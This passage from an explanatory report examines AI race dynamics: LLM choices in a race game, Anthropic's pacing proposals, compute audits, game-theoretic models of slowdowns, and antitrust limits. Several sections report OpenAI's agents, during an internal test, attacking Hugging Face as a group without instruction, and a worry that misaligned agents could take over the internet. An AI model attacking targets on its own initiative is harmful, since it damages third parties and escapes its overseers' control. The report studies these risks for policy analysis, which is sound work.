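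It is unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this in detail only on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time and expected payoffs only 17% of the time. Larger models may do better. Most of the seven were small, low-cost models, so the results are a poor guide to the strongest systems of late 2026.

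The researchers also ran 180 races among three, four or five copies of the two GPT models. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano chose it 84% to 87% of the time. Neither model became steadily more or less careful as the number of players grew. Adding players also changed the round payoffs and the length of the prompt, so the races do not isolate the effect of competition.

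In these larger races, GPT-5-nano took more risks when it was behind, choosing Unsafe 33% of the time in last place and 20% when leading or tied for the lead. When its instructions described a bold executive, the pattern reversed, with leaders choosing Unsafe 63% of the time and players in last place 50%. Pham and colleagues suspect that those leaders were ahead because they had often chosen Unsafe, the same difficulty as in the experiment with people. GPT-5.4-nano behaved almost the same in every position.

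The study does not independently confirm the original finding about people, because it uses the same data and shares both of the original authors.

### When the players are companies

After every round, players in the race game saw what their rival had chosen and how much risk the rival had accumulated. AI developers seldom publish comparable information, so a developer may misjudge how careful its rivals are. If companies copy one another as the players did, regular disclosure could help when rivals are careful and do harm when they are not.

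Companies decide through managers, boards and investors, which may reduce the influence of any one person's sense of fairness. But a company's formal policy can still make its behaviour depend on what others do, as in OpenAI's clause about rivals with weaker safeguards.

The race game probably exaggerates the value of winning. In the game, a half-step lead takes the whole prize, whereas OpenAI trails Anthropic in revenue and still earns billions. A company that can make money in second place has less reason to gamble on coming first. Companies would face pressure closer to the game's if investors or governments expected that whoever first built a much more powerful system would keep the lead permanently.

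The game also understates what a laggard can lose. The losing player never suffers a setback, but a real company can cause an accident and face lawsuits or lose customers without leading the race. This gives a lagging company a reason for caution that the players did not have. That reason is still weaker than the public would want, because part of the harm falls on others, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face.

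The experiments on shared goods leave out competition, because the tokens a player keeps don't harm other players. None of these experiments combines unequal wealth, a race, and safety work that protects everyone. A direct test would let players divide a budget between speed and a shared safety pool, and randomly assign both their budgets and their starting positions.

The experimenters fixed the pairs, but developers can also choose whom to work with. Wang and colleagues note that more productive people prefer to work with each other, which can widen the gap further. If leading developers shared safety work mainly among themselves, they could cooperate strongly with each other while laggards benefited little.

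## Proposals to pace the frontier, and whether a leader would wait

People in the race game tended to respond to a rival's Unsafe choice by choosing Unsafe themselves. In the autumn of 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed that AI developers slow down together instead. A developer that leads in capability gives up some of its lead time by slowing down. Restraint also resembles a weakest-link good, because the developer that slows down least determines how far capabilities get ahead of safety work.

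### What Anthropic proposed and what it does alone

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI now does much of the work of building the next generation of AI (recursive self-improvement), and progress has sped up sharply since about the summer. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents worked as a group against targets that nobody had told them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet.

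Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or cheating. He believes an extra year or two of alignment work could now greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps:

- Every frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have.
- Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law stands in the way.
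- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to giving the evaluators access. In October, its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had begun to receive this access.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The speed limit would be a waiting period in which developers could not use a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei suggests an initial period of 60 to 90 days, which a government agency could extend.

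Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days. It has also delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of general data. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay freed staff for security work, and the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues.

| | Anthropic alone | What needs other developers or governments |
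|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Employee-like access for METR | The same access at every frontier developer, required by law |
| Wait before a new model does capability research | 14 days | 60 to 90 days at first |
| Pace of training | Pretraining of one model delayed by at least six weeks, to January 2027 | Limits on the rate of progress across the industry |
| China | Nothing | An agreement between governments |

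The waits would delay superintelligence only slightly. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested them in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, where a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. The effect is small because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

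Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, criticizes Anthropic for accepting the longer wait only if its competitors do. He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome, whatever others do. Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, sees the short wait as a sign of investor pressure to keep up in the race.

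### Checking a slowdown through compute accounts

Rivals have little reason to trust a promise to slow down if they cannot check it. Larsen and Dean propose that developers publish how they use their compute. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, when and with what data. It would then sort the jobs into capability research and other uses and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the totals.

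In their example, capability research takes 66% of a developer's compute without pacing and 20% with it. The share that serves customers rises from about a fifth to 51%, so slowing research need not leave chips idle. A regulator that fixed the shares of compute, as in Gan's allocation model, would need accounts of this kind. These accounts could also help verify a waiting period, because the entries for internal AI use record which model did the work.

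Any job that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it improves safety too. This prevents a developer from relabelling useful research as safety work, but a company could still cheat by running experiments on compute outside the accounts or by misdescribing its experiments. Larsen and Dean do not think their basic method is strong enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that with additional auditing, the error could stay at about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

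### Two companies and a safety threshold

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government forcing them to. Their model lets the companies change speed at any time in response to each other, while some race models allow each developer only a single choice.

Each company chooses a speed between 0, which means pausing, and 1, which means racing. Its capability, A, grows at that speed. A safety threshold, X, stands for the state of alignment research or of society's preparations, and advances at a constant speed g, between 0 and 1. The risk that the companies share depends on how far the more capable one is above the threshold:

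D = max(A<sub>1</sub>, A<sub>2</sub>) − X

There is no risk while D is zero or less. Once D is above zero, a disaster can happen at any moment, and its hazard (its rate per unit of time) stays the same or rises as D grows. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A company that pauses while D is above zero remains at risk until safety catches up, because its existing systems are still dangerous.

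Until a disaster happens, company 1 earns profit at this rate:

e<sup>αA<sub>1</sub> − βA<sub>2</sub></sup>

Here α measures how much a company gains from its own capability, and β how much it loses from its rival's. If α is 2 and β is 1, each company's profit grows at a rate of 1 when both race and 0.5 when both move at half speed.

Fudenberg and Koh summarize the danger of a race as one number, the effective hazard. A race's actual hazard may rise over time. The effective hazard is the constant hazard that would make a race starting at the threshold worth the same to the companies as it is under the actual hazard.

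The outcome depends on how the effective hazard compares with the profit growth a company gives up when it slows from speed 1 to speed g. If both companies slow down, each gives up (1 − g)(α − β), because the rival's slower progress offsets part of the loss. A company that slows down alone gives up (1 − g)α. When g is 1/2, these amounts are 0.5 and 1.

| Effective hazard | In the example | What can happen in equilibrium |
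|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Below 0.5 | Both race, and lasting pacing from a tie at the threshold is impossible |
| Between the two | 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Above 1 | Pacing, but not unconditional racing |

In the middle range, both companies would be better off pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone. Suppose the effective hazard is 0.9, the leader in capability is exactly at the safety threshold, and the follower is 0.1 behind and always races. The leader could slow to half speed until the follower catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time, but it would then have to race as well. Per unit of the leader's initial profit rate, the slowdown is worth 0.3396 to it, while racing from the start is worth 0.3448. Slowing down is worth less because the leader avoids risk only for a short time and loses its lead.

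If the follower instead slows down once it has caught up, the same slowdown is worth about 0.370 to the leader, and waiting becomes the better choice. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after it catches up.

Anthropic's stated position fits this middle range. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait alone and wants a longer one for everyone, which follows the same pattern.

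The threat of a race can also support pacing. If the hazard never exceeds the upper cutoff, the companies can pace until either departs from the plan, and then race forever. Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards when a rival's are weaker are a milder form of this threat.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall from 0.5 and 1 to 0.2 and 0.4. With a constant hazard of 0.45 above the threshold, the companies have no alternative to racing when g is 0.5, but unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium when g is 0.8. Published alignment research could therefore make a leader more willing to wait. But the threshold in the model advances without any developer having to do safety research. A developer that left this research to others could slow the threshold's advance and weaken its rivals' reasons to pace.

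If the hazard grows with D, impatience works against pacing because the worst danger of a race comes later. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes strong commercial pressure to be impatient. Developers plan to spend trillions of dollars on AI and have to keep producing better models to justify their valuations.

### How the size of the lead affects the leader's choice

In the pacing equilibrium, the leader lets the follower catch up. The follower races while it is behind, which adds no risk because the danger depends only on the more capable company. Pacing therefore benefits the follower more than the leader. The table applies the model to the same example and shows each payoff relative to that company's own initial profit rate.

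| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| The leader slows, the follower catches up, and then both pace | 0.370 | 0.469 |
| Both slow at once, so the gap remains | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The leader would prefer to keep the gap, but that would require outside enforcement, because the follower can narrow it without raising the risk. A rule that cut every developer's capability research to 20% of its compute would come close to preserving the gap. If the leader and follower both started at 66%, the ratio between their research budgets would not change.

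A larger lead makes the leader less willing to wait, since waiting gives up the whole lead. If the hazard above the threshold is a constant 0.9, a leader at the threshold waits only if its profit is less than about 2.4 times the follower's. At a hazard of 0.6, that limit falls to about 1.14 times. If the hazard is above 1, the leader waits however far ahead it is, because slowing down is then worthwhile even against a rival that never stops racing.

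Companies also pause only when they are close to the safety threshold. If safety is far behind, a pause means a long period without growth in which existing systems could still cause a disaster, so the leader keeps racing. With a constant hazard of 0.9, even two evenly matched companies pause only if safety will catch up within about 0.12 units of time, a period in which racing would increase their profits by only about 13%. If alignment research is already years behind, companies that care only about profit would therefore be least likely to pause on their own.

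### Models that rivals cannot see

The leader's calculation changes if a rival can race in secret. Developers use their newest models internally before releasing them, so competitors may not learn of them until later. Fudenberg and Koh model this as a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it. During the lag, a company can race while its rival still paces, gaining a lead of (1 − g)L before the rival reacts.

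With a constant hazard of 0.9, pacing is worth 0.400 to each company. Breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival notices immediately, 0.372 if it notices after a lag of 0.2, and 0.410 if it notices after a lag of 1. Pacing lasts only if the lag is at most about 0.61. At a hazard of 0.6 the limit is about 0.09, so companies that see only a moderate danger need to know almost at once what their rivals are doing. If the effective hazard is above 1, pacing can last whatever the lag.

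Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early test. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

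For pacing, rivals need to know how fast a developer is advancing more than they need to know its methods. According to The Straits Times, METR published a finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. But rivals can't check that finding without the redacted evidence, and METR and Anthropic's own researchers found much of that evidence open to several interpretations.

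In the model, a new system creates no danger until its developer deploys it, so the model probably overstates the profit from secret racing. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an internal test. If a secret system can cause a disaster before it earns anything, racing in secret is less attractive to the company, though more dangerous for everyone else.

### A moratorium between a frontrunner and a laggard

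A lead has nearly the opposite effect in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026), which models two states that could develop superintelligence. Each state chooses once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses may still win later, and does so safely. Racing improves a state's chances of winning as much as an extra 0.15 of lead would, but a state that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control of the system.

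Let C be the harm from losing control, as a multiple of the benefit of winning safely. Let q be the rival's chance of winning when both states make the same choice. In the paper's case of a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, a state joins its rival in a pause if C is at least about 5.2q − 1. It pauses against a rival that races only if C is at least about 19.7q − 1. A larger lead lowers q for the frontrunner and raises it for the laggard, as these values from the formulas show:

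| Lead | Frontrunner's chance of winning if both choose alike | C at which the frontrunner joins a pause | C at which the laggard joins a pause | C at which the frontrunner pauses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| 0.2 | 88% | Any | 3.6 | 1.4 |

Suppose that losing control is three times as bad as winning is good. With a lead of 0 or 0.1, each state pauses if it trusts the other to pause, and races if it does not. With a lead of 0.2, the frontrunner pauses whether or not it trusts the laggard to, but the laggard races to overtake it, an outcome Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". A wider gap therefore makes the frontrunner more willing to pause and a joint moratorium harder to reach.

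The difference from Fudenberg and Koh's result comes mainly from how much of its lead a frontrunner loses by pausing. A state that pauses while its rival races loses the equivalent of 0.15 of lead, so a frontrunner that is 0.2 ahead remains the favourite. Among the companies, the follower keeps racing until it is level, so a leader that waits loses its whole lead. The laggards also differ, because a company that catches up has many years of profit to protect, while the lagging state has one chance at a prize that it will otherwise probably lose.

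The better model for AI developers depends on whether their race has an end. Companies that expect to keep selling competing systems are closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, while governments that expect the first superintelligence to settle the balance of power are closer to the other.

Doubt about whether superintelligence is possible makes a moratorium easier. If the uncertainty in the model doubles, a laggard 0.2 behind joins a pause once C reaches 1.6, instead of 3.6. The 15% risk is a rough figure based on surveys of experts. The model also ends as soon as one state wins, although the loser might continue and lose control of its own system. Two of the paper's authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe.

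### Whether the industry should police itself

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei is probably sincere but objects to letting AI companies shape their own regulation. He argues that Amodei consistently favours rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as tests and audits it already carries out.

Karpf is also sceptical of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors are there because governments require it and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would work beside people with the same skills and much higher pay, and might eventually apply to join them. Karpf expects the arrangement to resemble Enron's relationship with its auditor, Arthur Andersen, more than bank supervision.

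On independence, Anthropic replies that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. METR also had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted its report and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material. These protections help readers judge a report, but they do not give METR the power to stop anything, and Anthropic grants access voluntarily.

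Amodei answers the wider objection by asking for legislation. He warned in November that people should not trust big technology companies to regulate themselves (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). OpenAI had taken a similar position in June, when it said that no single laboratory or company should decide the pace of AI (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Support for legislation does not resolve Karpf's concern about who designs it. But fines and published audits would at least make a company's good intentions less important.

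Legislation was uncertain at the end of 2026. Stanton expected its prospects to improve when Democrats took control of Congress in January, but also expected resistance from the White House. President Trump had said in September that he would not slow AI down. The technical work is also unfinished. In July more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies, who said the world does not yet have the tools for pacing, signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop them (Fortune, 2026).

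### Whether antitrust law allows a joint slowdown

US antitrust law is an obstacle to an agreement among companies. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they ordinarily condemn agreements to limit output without considering the justification. A joint pause takes the form of an agreement to stop developing and releasing products.

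Felstead explains that the legal risk depends on the design. *Coordinated Pausing*, by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, describes four versions of a scheme in which developers pause after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities:

| How developers pause | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| They agree with each other to pause | High |
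| Each contracts with the same auditor, whose tests trigger pauses | Lower than with a direct agreement, but one company's failure still holds back another's products |
| The law requires them to pause | Mostly absent, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Verification and penalties for cheating make a pause more effective, but they also help to prove an agreement under antitrust law. A safety defence might fail. The Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public, because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is beneficial. Even a company that expected to win might not want to risk years of litigation and triple damages. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that this prospect can deter collaboration that clearly benefits the public.

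The pacing equilibrium in Fudenberg and Koh's model needs no agreement, since each company responds only to what it observes, so it resembles the version with the lowest legal risk. But when the hazard is in the middle range, racing is also an equilibrium, and companies may struggle to move from racing to pacing without discussing it. It might help if companies stated publicly what they would do if others slowed down. A statute would be more reliable, and Felstead considers it the cleanest solution, though unlikely soon. He does not want a general exemption for AI companies, which could become a cover for ordinary collusion.

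### Whether pacing protects incumbents

Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect established companies and their profits. Their concern is reasonable, because in Fudenberg and Koh's model, two companies that start tied at the threshold gain from pacing. At a hazard of 0.9, each gets 16% more (0.400 instead of 0.345), even though neither counts the harm a disaster would do to the public.

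That gain comes entirely from avoiding disaster. At a hazard of 0.4, pacing would lower each company's payoff from 0.417 to 0.400. A company that asked for a slowdown only to increase its profits would therefore have to believe that the danger was substantial. But the model leaves out new competitors, and a company might profit from a slowdown that kept them out of the market.

If a pacing rule applies only at the frontier, an option that Larsen and Dean also consider, laggards can catch up and the follower gains most, while a rule that reduces everyone's research in proportion preserves the leader's advantage. A leader's willingness to accept a frontier-only rule would therefore be better evidence of its motives than its support for pacing in general. Fudenberg and Koh's model omits a safety drawback of such a rule, which is that more developers would reach dangerous capabilities and some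 of them might have weak safeguards.

### Developers outside the agreement

An agreement among American companies would not bind Chinese ones. Anthropic warned in June that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

The size of the lead limits how long a partial agreement can delay the frontier. Suppose the pacing developers have a nine-month lead, the upper end of Ahmed's estimate for Chinese models, and slow to half speed while the outsiders continue at full speed. Their lead lasts 18 months, during which they make nine months' progress, so they delay the frontier by nine months and use up their lead. At any speed, the delay cannot exceed the initial lead unless the outsiders slow down too, so a nine-month lead alone could not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

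In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China were determined to race regardless, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. He would seek cooperation with China while keeping export controls in place.

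Outsiders may slow down somewhat when the leaders do, because slower American releases would give Chinese developers less to distil. Chip controls could also lengthen the lead, which would allow more time for pacing.

An outsider that caught up would have its own reason to slow down, because a disaster would end its profits too. The strength of that reason depends on how dangerous the outsider thinks the technology is. In the example from Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that put the hazard at 0.4 would expect to earn more by racing, even if its rival put the hazard at 0.9 and had already slowed down.
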